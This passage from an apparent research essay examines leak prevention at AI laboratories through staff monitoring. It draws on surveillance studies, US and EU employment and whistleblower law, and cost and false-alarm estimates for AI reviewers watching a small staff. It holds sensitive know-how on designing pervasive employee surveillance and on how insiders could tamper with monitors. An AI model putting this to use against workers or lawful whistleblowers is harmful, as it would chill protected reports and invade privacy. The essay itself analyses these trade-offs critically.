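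In a 2006 experiment, *The Hidden Costs of Control*, the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld studied how people respond to distrust. A participant in the role of worker received 120 points and chose how many to give to a participant in the role of boss, who received double that number. Before the worker chose, the boss could require a minimum or leave the choice free.

When the boss could require a minimum of 10 points, workers gave an average of 23 if the boss left them free and 17.5 if the boss imposed the minimum. Imposing a minimum of 5 cut the average even more, from about 25 to 12. A minimum of 20 made little difference, because it forced the least generous workers to give more, which made up for much of the lost goodwill. Weak control was therefore the worst policy, because it showed distrust without forcing workers to give much.

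Monitoring that a leaker can easily avoid could have the same weakness. Every employee would learn that the laboratory did not trust them, yet a determined leaker could still pass on secrets in a conversation at home. But the experiment tested a restriction on people's choices, not surveillance, and the stakes were small. In 2012, Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner repeated the versions with the lower minimums with 476 people and found much smaller hidden costs, usually too small to make the control counterproductive.

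Still, even a very small effect would matter at a laboratory with few leakers, because a few new grievances could lead to more leaks than monitoring prevents. At the Los Alamos rate of about one known spy per 2,000 person-years, a laboratory with 40 staff would expect 0.2 spies in ten years, and monitoring that stopped half of them would prevent 0.1 leaks. That benefit would disappear if the monitoring also provoked one successful leak per 4,000 person-years. If one percent of staff would otherwise leak each year, the same monitoring would prevent two leaks over the decade, and it would have to provoke one per 200 person-years to cancel the benefit.

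No existing study could detect an effect as rare as one leak in 4,000 person-years, so a laboratory would have to decide without good data. It could reduce the risk by checking discreetly before accusing anyone its software flags. This would spare most innocent people a wrongful accusation of disloyalty, which creates a much stronger grievance than merely knowing that software scans the company's email.

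Monitoring also gives staff something new to leak. The public knows about OpenAI's special version of ChatGPT for finding leakers because somebody told a reporter. That leak did not reveal a training method to rivals, but an employee who first contacts a journalist about surveillance may later tell the same journalist about other things.

### What makes monitoring acceptable

Staff react differently depending on why they think the employer is monitoring them. In the 2020 version of their analysis, Ravid and colleagues found that monitoring meant to hold people accountable, which includes preventing losses, had a correlation of −0.20 with staff attitudes. The correlation was 0.05 for administrative and safety monitoring, which includes protecting the organisation from harm. It was −0.27 when the employer gave no clear reason, but that figure comes from only three samples and the true effect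 could be zero.

Monitoring for leaks could fit either of the first two categories. A laboratory could present it as a search for thieves among the staff, or as protection for staff against foreign agents who might target them. The second description would probably cause less resentment, as long as staff believed it. They would have good reason to doubt it if the first person disciplined had talked to a journalist about safety. But a better reason for the monitoring may not make it less stressful, because stress rose by similar amounts for every purpose Ravid and colleagues could compare.

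According to Scientific American, Ravid's analysis found that workers who understood how their employer monitored them and used the data felt more fairly treated and more satisfied than those who got little explanation. Deterrence also requires some openness, but a leaker could use a full account of the detection rules to avoid them. As a compromise, a laboratory could tell staff which systems it monitors, who can read the results and how to contest an accusation, while keeping the alert thresholds secret.

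Who can see the data also matters. FAU's *How social context can change perceptions of electronic performance monitoring* (2025) describes a scenario study with 886 participants. When managers had access to the data, people felt that monitoring invaded their privacy more, were more anxious about being evaluated and were less willing to accept the system. This supports sending an AI reviewer's output to a small security team and keeping it from the managers who decide on pay and promotion. However, the participants were reacting to imagined workplaces, and people might adjust to a real system or come to dislike it more.

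AI could make this separation easier, because software could read thousands of innocent messages without any person seeing them. But people may object to being judged by a machine. In *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance* (2024), Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek report four experiments with about 1,200 people in total. In one, participants brainstormed ideas for a theme park while either a person or an AI system supposedly monitored them. Those who thought an AI was watching came up with fewer ideas and criticised the surveillance more. Describing the monitoring as a way to help people improve, not to evaluate them, reduced the difference between reactions to AI and human monitoring.

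The AI in these experiments judged the quality of people's work. An AI that only checks messages for leaks might bother people less. The results are still a reason not to let the software issue accusations itself. An innocent employee would probably find it easier to explain an odd file transfer to an investigator than to contest a score.

Removing monitoring can also reduce output. Scientific American describes a 2024 study of remote workers on Upwork, a freelancing platform, in which the productivity of top performers fell by nearly 20 percent when they were allowed to turn off monitoring software but not told why. It did not fall when they were told they had earned the option through impressive work.

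Trust in the employer may matter more than any detail of the monitoring system. In a survey by Brinson, people with more privacy concerns reacted more strongly against monitoring, and that reaction was associated with lower job satisfaction. But trust in the employer was even more strongly associated with acceptance. A survey cannot show whether trust makes people accept monitoring or whether acceptable monitoring builds trust. If trust comes first, a laboratory should introduce monitoring while relations with its staff are good, because introducing it during a leak investigation, when staff are afraid, would be much harder.

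In comments quoted by Advisory Board (2022), Thiel and colleagues also recommend treating staff fairly and presenting monitoring as a way to empower people instead of punishing them. Staff are unlikely to believe that a system that searches their messages to catch leakers is there to empower them. Fair procedures are a more realistic goal, such as giving reasons for an accusation and hearing the person's side before a dismissal. Such procedures could limit damage like the reported fear among OpenAI staff after the three dismissals.

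People may also get used to monitoring. König told Scientific American that workers may improve briefly but then return to their normal routines. If resentment also fades, the harm to morale would shrink over time. But monitoring does not deter people much once they stop noticing it, so a laboratory might have to remind staff of it regularly, and each reminder could revive some of the resentment.

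### Secrecy and tracking software at AI companies

AI companies have tried some of these controls, though the evidence about their effects comes from news reports. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tightened its security after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model that January. One measure, called "tenting", limited information about a project to approved staff. Staff developing OpenAI's o1 model had to check that a colleague was also approved for the project before discussing it in a shared space.

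This made work harder for some staff. One person told the newspaper that people had access to either everything or nothing. OpenAI seems to have improved the system over time by giving people access to the particular projects they needed. Strict compartments can therefore become less disruptive as an employer learns who has to work together. But that takes time, and in a fast-moving field the groups may change before the access rules do.

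One advantage of tenting for morale is that it applies to whole groups. A researcher outside a project may be annoyed at having to ask for a document, but the restriction does not suggest that the company suspects them personally. Tenting can still create differences in status, because the people inside the tent know things their colleagues do not. Someone who loses access after years on a project may take it as an insult, particularly if nobody explains why.

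xAI used a more intrusive tool on some of its lower-paid staff. In July 2025, Business Insider reported that the company had told its tutors, who help train its Grok chatbot, to install tracking software called Hubstaff. The software could record the websites and applications people used during working hours and take screenshots. Some tutors objected, especially to installing it on their own computers. xAI then let people who had a company computer, or had asked for one, avoid putting it on a personal machine.

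xAI's stated aim was to manage the tutors' work, not to stop leaks, so the case resembles the call centres in the research more than a secret laboratory. The objections to using personal computers are still relevant. An employer that provides separate devices for work can monitor them closely while leaving people's home computers alone.

### Who would accept the conditions

Monitoring could also affect who takes a job. Ethical Systems' *Workplace Surveillance* summarises a 2017 study by Holt, Lang and Sutton, which found that candidates may be less likely to accept an offer from a company described as monitoring its staff heavily. Candidates also saw the company as less ethical, even when given the most common justifications for monitoring. The advice to explain the purpose of monitoring may therefore help with current staff who trust their employer, but do little to persuade a candidate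 with several offers.

Ethical Systems reports that monitoring may increase turnover, perhaps because it lowers job satisfaction. This matters even if the laboratory can easily fill the vacancies, because researchers who leave take their knowledge with them, and most of the employer's monitoring no longer covers them. A control that prevents one leak but drives two researchers to a competitor could leave the laboratory's secrets less safe. Restrictive conditions can drive out a senior scientist quickly, as when Edward Condon resigned from Los Alamos, partly over its secrecy rules.

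Foreign researchers also face the risk that governments will restrict what they can see. US export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export. The June 2026 letter that briefly cut off Anthropic's foreign employees from two of its models was one such restriction. Nobody has shown that it caused people to leave or turn down offers, but it gave foreign researchers reason to doubt that a job at an American laboratory would guarantee access to the systems they came to work on.

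American laboratories depend heavily on people from abroad. For its *Global AI Talent Tracker*, the think tank MacroPolo studied researchers who had papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Among the top researchers working at American institutions, about 63 percent had taken their first degree outside the United States, including 38 percent in China. A first degree is only a rough guide to nationality, because some people study abroad and many immigrants later become citizens.

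An AI monopolist could be choosier because it would need few people. It might find 40 American citizens who would accept almost any conditions. But the people who understood its systems best would probably be those who had built them, and many would be foreign. If the laboratory replaced them, it would lose their expertise and send people with valuable knowledge elsewhere.

Several million people in the United States accept vetting for cleared or other sensitive jobs, so intrusive conditions do not make recruitment impossible. But that workforce excludes people who refused such conditions, and security clearances normally go only to US citizens, so it is weak evidence of what a foreign AI researcher would accept. High pay might persuade some staff to stay, but senior AI researchers can earn very large salaries elsewhere, so compensating them for lost privacy would be expensive. Pay would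 also do little to calm someone who felt that the laboratory had treated them as a suspect.

A sense of mission may be more effective at getting staff to tolerate surveillance, as it was at wartime Los Alamos. But an AI monopolist might need its staff to accept similar conditions for much longer, with no obvious end date. It would also have to keep them convinced that the monopoly was worth protecting. Someone who lost that conviction would have less reason to put up with the surveillance, and possibly a reason to leak.

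## What the law lets an employer watch

In the United States, an employer can legally read almost everything that passes through its own systems, but it has much less freedom to search personal phones, record conversations or use lie detectors. European employers need a stronger reason for most kinds of monitoring. California's rules matter most here because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based there.

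### Company accounts and devices

Federal wiretap law covers messages and calls in transit, while the Stored Communications Act covers messages already on a server. Illegal interception is punishable by up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000, or $500,000 for an organisation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Privacy*.

Employers usually avoid liability by getting consent. Federal law allows an interception if one party consents beforehand, so a company can have staff accept a monitoring policy when they join. The wiretap provisions in the U.S. Code (2021) also let a communication service provider intercept messages when necessary to run the service or protect its own rights or property. The exception for stored messages is broader and covers any access the provider authorises, according to the text on govinfo, the government's publishing site.

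The insurance company Nationwide feared that one of its agents was revealing secrets to competitors, so it searched its server for his emails. In *Fraser v. Nationwide* (2003), a federal appeals court held that the search was lawful because the messages were on Nationwide's own system. An employer that used AI to look for leaks on its own server would probably have the same defence.

Some states also require disclosure. New York employers must give new staff written notice of electronic monitoring, and larger companies in California must tell staff what personal information they collect and why.

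### Personal phones and accounts

California Labor Code section 980 bars an employer from asking someone to disclose the password to a personal social media account, open the account in the employer's presence, or divulge what it contains. The section defines "social media" broadly enough to include email, text messages and photographs. The California Legislature's *AB 1844* (2012) contains the original text, and Public.Law's *Labor Code section 980* shows the same wording in force in June 2026.

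The law makes an exception for investigations of alleged misconduct. The employer may then ask an employee to divulge personal content that it reasonably believes is relevant, as long as it uses the content only for that investigation or a related proceeding. The exception mentions divulging content, but not handing over a password or opening an account while the employer watches.

The legality of OpenAI's phone inspections in September 2026 may therefore depend on what the investigators asked for. A request for copies of particular Signal messages would fit the exception more easily than a request to unlock a phone and scroll through the app. OpenAI could argue that showing a chat on a screen is one way of divulging it, and the wording permits that reading.

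Section 980 forbids an employer to punish someone for refusing an unlawful request, but not for refusing a lawful one, and most private employers in California can dismiss staff without giving a reason. The state's Labor Commissioner does not have to investigate violations, so an employee may need to hire a lawyer to enforce the law. An employer can largely avoid these disputes by issuing work phones, because it may demand the passwords to its own devices.

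An AI company may also be able to look for leaks in accounts that staff or their contacts hold as customers. In 2012 Microsoft searched a blogger's Hotmail account to find out who had given him unreleased Windows code, and traced the leak to an employee. It cited its terms of service as permission for the search. After the search became public in 2014, critics objected and Microsoft promised to refer such cases to the police. The Stored Communications Act's exception for providers would still let another company do the same, subject to its own privacy promises and other privacy laws.

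### Conversations

The federal one-party rule also applies to spoken conversations, but California's Penal Code section 632 requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to being recorded. Violators can face up to a year in jail, and the people they record can sue for $5,000 per violation.

A laboratory in California that wanted AI to transcribe every meeting would need consent from visitors as well as staff. But a conversation is not confidential under the statute if the participants could reasonably expect it to be recorded, so clear signs and a written policy might be enough. The statute therefore restricts hidden microphones more than open ones. It also applies to staff, so a researcher who secretly records a manager ordering a cover-up may be committing a crime.

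### Lie detectors and emotions

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring or suggesting that staff take a lie detector test. It covers polygraphs, voice stress analysers and similar devices for judging honesty. An AI system used to detect lies from a person's voice might count as a lie detector under the Act.

An employer investigating a specific loss, such as theft or industrial espionage, may ask an employee to take a polygraph. The employee must have had access to the missing property, and the employer must reasonably suspect the employee was involved and explain why in writing before the test. Under Labor Department rules, access alone is not enough for reasonable suspicion, so an employer could not test 12 people just because they could all open two leaked documents. The employer also cannot dismiss someone for failing or refusing the test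 unless it has other evidence.

Government employers are exempt from the US restrictions on polygraph testing, and federal agencies may test staff at some defence and intelligence contractors. The test may be of little use to them. In 2003 the US National Research Council worked through an example with ten spies among 10,000 employees. A polygraph set to catch eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 innocent people, even on generous assumptions about its accuracy.

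From January 2027, a new California law, AB 1883, will also ban AI surveillance tools that infer or predict an employee's emotional state, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. An AI reviewer could still look for trade secrets in outgoing messages, but scoring staff for resentment would be legally risky. The law has a safety exception of unclear scope, and a laboratory might argue that preventing the theft of a dangerous model is a safety purpose.

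### Europe

The leading European case is *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017). Bogdan Bărbulescu, a Romanian sales engineer, had set up a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. In July 2007 the company recorded his messages for more than a week, found private exchanges with his brother and fiancée, and dismissed him. The European Court of Human Rights ruled by 11 votes to 6 that Romania's courts had failed to protect his privacy. He knew the company banned personal use, but the Romanian courts had not established whether it had warned him that it might read his messages.

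Under the ruling, national courts must consider whether the employer gave notice, how much it read, why it needed to, and whether something less intrusive would have worked. They must also consider the consequences for the employee and any safeguards. An employer needs a stronger justification for reading what people wrote than for recording whom they wrote to.

Permanent AI review of every message would be hard to defend under these tests. A laboratory could argue that no human sees the innocent messages and that the secrets are exceptionally valuable, but it would still have to explain why tighter access limits would not be enough. Targeted surveillance is easier to justify. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), the same court accepted ten days of hidden filming at a supermarket whose manager had good reason to suspect serious theft.

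Employers can also rely less on consent under European data-protection law. Regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer, so a signed monitoring policy is usually not enough. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In 2020 Hamburg's regulator fined the clothing company H&M €35.3 million because managers at a service centre had kept notes on employees' illnesses, family problems and religious beliefs. In December 2024 the French regulator fined a small property company €40,000 for continuously recording video and sound of its staff and using software to take regular screenshots of their computers.

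The EU's AI Act has banned most emotion recognition at work since February 2025. The ban covers only systems that use biometric data, such as faces, voices or typing patterns, so it generally doesn't apply to software that detects anger in the wording of an email. The National Law Review's summary of California's AB 1883 mentions no such limit, so California may be stricter than the EU on this point.

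The EU's AI Act treats AI systems as high-risk if they monitor workers' behaviour or inform dismissals. Employers will have to tell staff about these systems and assign people to oversee them. Those duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027.

### Disclosures the law protects

Staff have a legal right to reveal some of the information their employer wants to keep secret. The main American protections differ in whom they cover and who may receive the information.

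| Law | People covered | Protected disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | All employees | Suspected violations of law, to the government or to someone at the company with authority |
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic dangers, to the state Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people at the company |
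| Securities rule 21F-17 | Anyone | Possible securities violations, to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) |
| Defend Trade Secrets Act (2016) | Anyone | Trade secrets, in confidence to an official or a lawyer, to report a suspected violation |
| National Labor Relations Act (1935) | Most private-sector staff below management | Pay and working conditions, among colleagues and often to outsiders |

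SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, matters because many AI dangers don't involve breaking any law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but the law had offered him little protection.

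California's *SB 53* bars an AI developer from retaliating against a covered employee for reporting a reasonable belief that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The danger must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

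California's protection for whistleblowers has gaps. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that "covered employee" could mean only the safety team or nearly everyone involved in information security. The law doesn't cover contractors, whom legislators removed from an earlier draft, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. LawAI also considers the state's $10,000 penalty for retaliation too small to deter a large developer, although an employee could sue for damages.

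A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover contractors and former employees and protect reports of security flaws that might let a foreign power steal AI technology. Its sponsors say restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage people from going to the government (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). Senator Chuck Grassley tried to speed the bill through in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November (Legal 500, *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*, 2026). Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues warn that it could still leave out employees who report violations of state AI law and evaluators contracted to test models (*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2026).

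Securities rules limit how an employer can run a leak investigation. In 2015 the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 for making witnesses in internal investigations sign a warning that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter without the legal department's approval. The SEC did not know of anyone the warning had stopped from reporting.

Labour law protects employees' right to discuss the monitoring, because surveillance is a working condition. The National Labor Relations Act excludes supervisors, but it defines them as people with authority over other employees. A researcher who directs only AI systems might still be protected, unless the courts treated the job as managerial.

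### When the detector finds a lawful report

A researcher who believes that her laboratory is hiding a dangerous failure might open test results from outside her project, copy a few pages and contact a lawyer through an encrypted app. A spy might do the same things in the same order, so a detector good enough to catch the spy would probably flag the researcher too.

Lawful reports could easily outnumber cases of espionage. If one employee in 50 made a lawful report each year, a laboratory with 40 staff would have eight in a decade. At the Los Alamos rate it would have 0.2 spies, so a perfect detector of disclosures would find 40 lawful reports for every spy.

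Most of these laws forbid retaliation but allow the employer to find out who made a report. SB 53 requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel, yet an employer that records keystrokes could identify anyone who used it from a work computer. LawAI notes that an employee may use the channel in good faith but is protected from retaliation only with reasonable cause to believe what they reported. An employee whom the employer identified could therefore have no claim under the section on retaliation.

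An unmonitored line to a few fixed recipients, such as the Attorney General's office and an independent lawyer, would work better for legally protected reports than telling the monitoring software to ignore them. The software would have to read a message to decide whether the law protected it, and a spy could disguise a leak as a complaint. A spy could not use the line to reach a rival unless one of the recipients helped.

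The employer would benefit too. In a retaliation case, the employee generally has to show that the people who dismissed them knew about the report, and a company that reads everything will find it hard to deny that.

### Dismissals by software

On 30 September 2026 California's governor signed SB 947, often called the "No Robo Bosses Act". From July 2027, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. The law covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace human judgement (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 947*, 2026). It would probably cover a system that ranked likely leakers.

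If the employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the result using the underlying data or other evidence, such as witness interviews. If that person cannot, the employer may not use the result. An employee dismissed this way must receive a written notice and can ask for a description of which of their data the system used. For a laboratory with a few dozen staff, the extra work would be small.

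The law would help someone like Chris, the simulated employee whose account a thief had used, if the reviewer read the login records carefully, but less so if the reviewer simply approved the software's conclusion. National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* notes that the statute does not define "primarily relies", so an employer could claim that the software only pointed investigators towards a suspect. The legislature also dropped a provision that would have let workers sue for damages, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, which carries a civil penalty of $500 per violation.

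SB 947 also prohibits employers from using an automated system to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and then acting against them because of that prediction. A laboratory could break this rule by training software on past leaks to the press or regulators and then taking sensitive projects away from the people the software flagged.

### Governments can lift these limits

Several of these laws have exceptions for government or defence work. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. SB 947 exempts automated systems that an employer reasonably needs to meet a federal contract for national security or defence products. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A laboratory that worked mainly for the Pentagon might be exempt from much of this regulation under current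 law.

Congress could remove other protections. A congressional office cited in Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) says a federal package under discussion would replace state frontier safety laws, including California's, with national rules. The package would leave general privacy laws in place, so section 980 would probably survive.

Presidents can act faster. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the June export controls on Anthropic also forced it to withdraw two models from public use. Members of both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the controls, a legal technology firm sued, and the government rescinded them by the end of June. This resistance depended on outsiders knowing what had happened. Staff at a secret laboratory would have more trouble finding allies, especially if the government could keep the evidence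 out of court by calling it a state secret.

If the US government ran the laboratory, its staff would gain one protection that private employees lack, because the Constitution's ban on unreasonable searches applies to public employers. But the protection is limited. In *City of Ontario v. Quon* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a police department's review of an officer's messages on a work pager.

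An authoritarian state could search homes, seize phones, forbid travel and threaten relatives without needing a legal exemption. It could therefore watch the parts of a person's life that a private employer in California cannot lawfully monitor. A company backed by such a state could ask the police to do these things.

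## A few dozen people and unlimited AI reviewers

An AI monopolist with 40 staff and few legal limits could watch its people more thoroughly than any employer described so far, because it could assign as many AI systems to the job as it liked. The censors at Los Alamos could not listen to every telephone call, and US agencies still record far more than their analysts can read.

### The case that it would work

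Staff who do their research by instructing AI systems leave a written record of most of their work. The laboratory could add their messages, files and screens to this record, along with transcripts of every conversation on its premises. An AI reviewer could read all of this the same day and compare each action with the task the person was working on. It could find hundreds of odd searches like Jack Teixeira's, which were discovered only after his arrest, and questions like the ones Alfozan put to OpenAI's internal AI tool, which were read only after someone found a recorder.

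The laboratory could also cut each person's access to almost nothing, because people who no longer do the detailed work rarely need the details. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, gives the hypothetical example of a researcher who needs to know how well a secret training recipe works with different kinds of data. At a careless company, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At a stricter one, somebody cleared for the recipe writes a summary that answers the question without revealing the method, and the system logs the transfer. An AI system could write that summary in seconds, so the restriction would cause much less delay than it does today.

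If a secret leaked, few people could be the source. If only three of the 40 people knew a method, for example, there would be only three suspects. That should deter anyone who expects a rival to use the secret openly.

### What the reading would cost

If 40 people each produce 100,000 tokens of text a day, the reviewer has to read 4 million. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) Anthropic's standard input price for Claude Opus 5.5 is $4 per million tokens, so a day's reading costs $16. With Claude Fable 5.1, it costs $40.

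The 100,000-token allowance is generous. It is about 55,000 words, or roughly six hours of continuous talking, by the conversion rate in MetaCTO's *Claude API Pricing 2026*, a guide from a software company. If the system took a screenshot every minute for eight hours, at 1,500 tokens each, the images would add about $115 a day for the whole staff, more than the text would cost. Text and images together would cost about $33,000 in a year of 250 working days, less than a tenth of Alfozan's salary at OpenAI.

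Looking for patterns that develop slowly takes more reading. Most current Claude models can take in a million tokens at once, enough for ten working days of one person's text. Rereading the last ten days for all 40 people every night would cost $160, or $80 with Anthropic's 50 percent discount for large jobs that can wait. Someone who copied a few files a day for a year, as Linwei Ding did, would still look ordinary in any ten-day period. To catch this person, the system would have to search older records or keep summaries of them.

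These are prices for outside customers, and a monopolist would pay only for its own computing power. Either way, cost would not limit the monitoring.

### Five false alarms a year

Suppose the reviewer wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent staff each month. The system that flagged about 23 percent of innocent users over 501 days in the CERT test did slightly worse, at about 1.6 percent a month. With 40 people, there would be 40 × 12 × 0.01 = 4.8 false alarms a year, so one investigator could spend two months on each.

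Nearly all of the alarms would still concern innocent people. If each employee has a 0.5 percent chance of trying to leak in a given year, and the reviewer catches 80 percent of attempts, it will raise about one correct alarm and 30 false ones every six years. Both percentages are invented, but the assumed attempt rate is already ten times the rate of known spies at Los Alamos.

An investigator who has heard 30 innocent explanations in a row may be too ready to accept the next one. The laboratory could guard against this by staging fake leaks without warning the investigator. If false alarms were independent, an innocent employee who stayed 20 years would have a 91 percent chance of at least one. In a group of 40, colleagues would probably hear about many investigations, so even a discreet inquiry could embarrass someone and create a grievance.

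Adding more AI reviewers would not solve this problem, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Different models can also share a mistake, as when eight of ten misjudged the simulated employee whose account a thief had used.

Comparing people with their colleagues also becomes unreliable when the staff is small. If only four people do similar work and their activity follows a bell curve, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 3.7 times the software's estimate (a 95 percent interval), so an action that looks extreme may be ordinary. With 100 colleagues, the range would narrow to about 0.9 to 1.2. Many of the 40 might have no human colleague in a similar job, and the AI systems around them work too differently to provide a baseline. The reviewer would have to rely mainly on each person's past activity and assigned tasks.

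### Why the length of the monopoly matters

A small yearly risk adds up if the monopoly has to last for decades. The table shows the chance of at least one successful leak, using the invented 0.5 percent chance that each employee tries to leak in a given year.

| Staff | Attempts stopped | 2 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80% | 8% | 33% | 55% |
| 40 | 95% | 2% | 10% | 18% |
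| 10 | 80% | 2% | 10% | 18% |
| 10 | 95% | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |

The same surveillance could therefore look excellent during a two-year project and fail over 20 years. Cutting the staff from 40 to 10 helps as much as raising the share of leak attempts stopped from 80 to 95 percent, because each change divides the number of successful leaks by four. Cutting staff may be easier than improving a detector that is already good.

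The result depends heavily on the invented attempt rate. At the Los Alamos rate, the first row's 20-year figure would fall from 55 to 8 percent.

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) estimates how often people expose a secret they share, using three scandals: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee study that withheld syphilis treatment from Black men, and the FBI's unreliable forensic tests. The estimates range from about 4 to 245 in a million per person per year. At those rates, a secret shared by 40 people would have a 0.3 to 18 percent chance of being exposed within 20 years.

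Grimes chose his figures to make secrecy look as easy as possible, so the true leak rates were probably higher. For PRISM, for example, he counted all 30,000 NSA staff as if they all knew about the programme. His cases also involve public exposure, mostly by people who objected to what they saw, so they are weak evidence about someone who quietly sells a method to a rival.

### Memory and private life

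The system can stop only the leak attempts it can observe. If more than one in five happened away from the laboratory and its devices, even perfect monitoring of both would stop fewer than 80 percent.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some of the most valuable ideas in AI are compact enough to leak in a conversation at a party. In elicitation, an intelligence technique, someone steers a friendly conversation so that the other person reveals more than they intended, possibly without realizing it. AI researchers may be especially vulnerable because they are used to discussing technical ideas and may misjudge which details are secret.

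OpenAI warns its staff about people who use sex or romance to get close to a target, according to Mint. A relationship like that could develop over months without producing anything at work for an AI reviewer to read. The reviewer might detect that the employee seemed happier or left earlier, but many people with a new partner show the same changes.

The opponent could also be patient. RAND's definition of the most serious kind of state operation allows for 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Against a laboratory with 40 staff, that is 25 people and up to $25 million for each employee.

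### From protecting files to protecting people's knowledge

RAND's earlier advice dealt with model weights, a simpler target. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) set out five security levels for defending weights against increasingly capable attackers. According to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a co-author's company, the study identified 38 distinct methods of attack. In a newsletter about the study, RAND highlighted three steps companies could take right away: reducing the number of people authorised to reach the weights, running insider threat programmes, and hiring outsiders to simulate attacks. That approach suits weights because they are large files that a company can keep on a few guarded servers.

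The 2026 study extends the five levels to research ideas, which can also sit in documents, conversations and people's heads. Each level includes the measures below it. The upper three contain most of the measures for watching staff:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures aimed at staff |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Criminal groups and disgruntled employees | Behaviour analytics, spot checks, screening of new staff, no personal devices for research |
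| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Monitoring of message content, building entry and travel, reporting of risky relationships, searches on leaving secure areas |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | No remote work, travel restrictions, government clearance or its equivalent, possibly living on site |

The kind of communications monitoring that AI makes cheap thus first appears at level 4. Level 5 adds control over where people live and whom they meet. These controls restrict private conversations that AI reviewers cannot monitor.

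The levels are based on the judgement of 20 experts and a review of published work. Nobody has measured what share of leaks each level would stop, and RAND claims only that level 5 "could plausibly" stop most top-priority operations. The experts largely agreed that insiders were a primary risk, but disagreed about whether measures that damage productivity and an organisation's culture are worth it.

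An AI monopolist might have to keep the same staff living on site for 20 years or replace them, and anyone replaced would leave knowing its secrets. If staff lived with partners and children, the laboratory would have to restrict or monitor those family members too.

### People who leave

Former staff, whom most monitoring no longer covers, could add nearly as much risk as current staff. Suppose four of the 40 staff leave each year and the laboratory replaces them. If their knowledge stays valuable for two years, and they are as likely to attempt a leak as current staff, the laboratory should expect 0.74 leaks from former staff over 20 years. It should expect only 0.8 from the more numerous current staff, because monitoring stops 80 percent of their attempts. Including former staff raises the chance of at least one leak in 20 years from 55 to 79 percent.

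Departures also reduce the benefit of a smaller staff. If a laboratory cut its staff from 40 to 10, 30 people would leave with current knowledge. On the same assumptions, there would be a 26 percent chance that at least one of them leaked something within two years. The 5 percent figure for ten people applies only to a laboratory that started with ten, or that made its cuts long enough ago for the former staff's knowledge to be out of date.

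A company could reduce the risk by paying people to do harmless work until their knowledge is out of date. At Alfozan's salary, two years for 30 people would cost about $23 million, which is little compared with the value of a monopoly. But the employees would have to agree, and California does not enforce most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. The company would also have to guess how long each idea will stay valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks, while others may remain uniquely valuable for years.

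### Leaders who exempt themselves

Executives have plausible reasons to keep an AI reviewer out of their conversations, which can involve legal advice, negotiations with governments and decisions about pay. They also have authority over the security team, so they may be able to exempt themselves. Yet they are among the people a rival would most like to overhear, and the hidden recorder at OpenAI was in a conference room for executives.

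Exempting even a few people in a small staff would make a leak much more likely. The safest laboratory in the earlier table has ten people and stops 95 percent of attempts. If two of the ten were exempt and nobody stopped their attempts, the chance of a successful leak in 20 years would rise from 5 to 21 percent.

Applying the same rules to leaders would also make the system fairer, and staff might resent it less. An outside auditor or a reviewer who answers to the board could check the leaders' records, so that junior security staff would not have to investigate their own employer.

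### Who controls the monitor

Somebody has to decide what the AI looks for, who receives its alerts and who can switch it off. That person could tell it to ignore a friend, or to flag anyone who contacts a regulator. Anyone who can alter the logs could make a colleague look guilty. The leaker may also be an employee who helps run the monitoring, like Nathan Laatsch.

RAND's level 4 includes several protections against a single dishonest administrator. Two people must act together to reach the most sensitive information. Staff with unusual privileges have to take holidays and change duties, so that someone else does their job and may notice misuse. Security logs go on storage that nobody can overwrite. These measures work less well in a group of 40, where two administrators may have been friends for years and nobody else may have the skills to take over. Requiring an outsider to approve any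 change to the monitor would provide a more independent check, though the outsider would become another target for recruitment.

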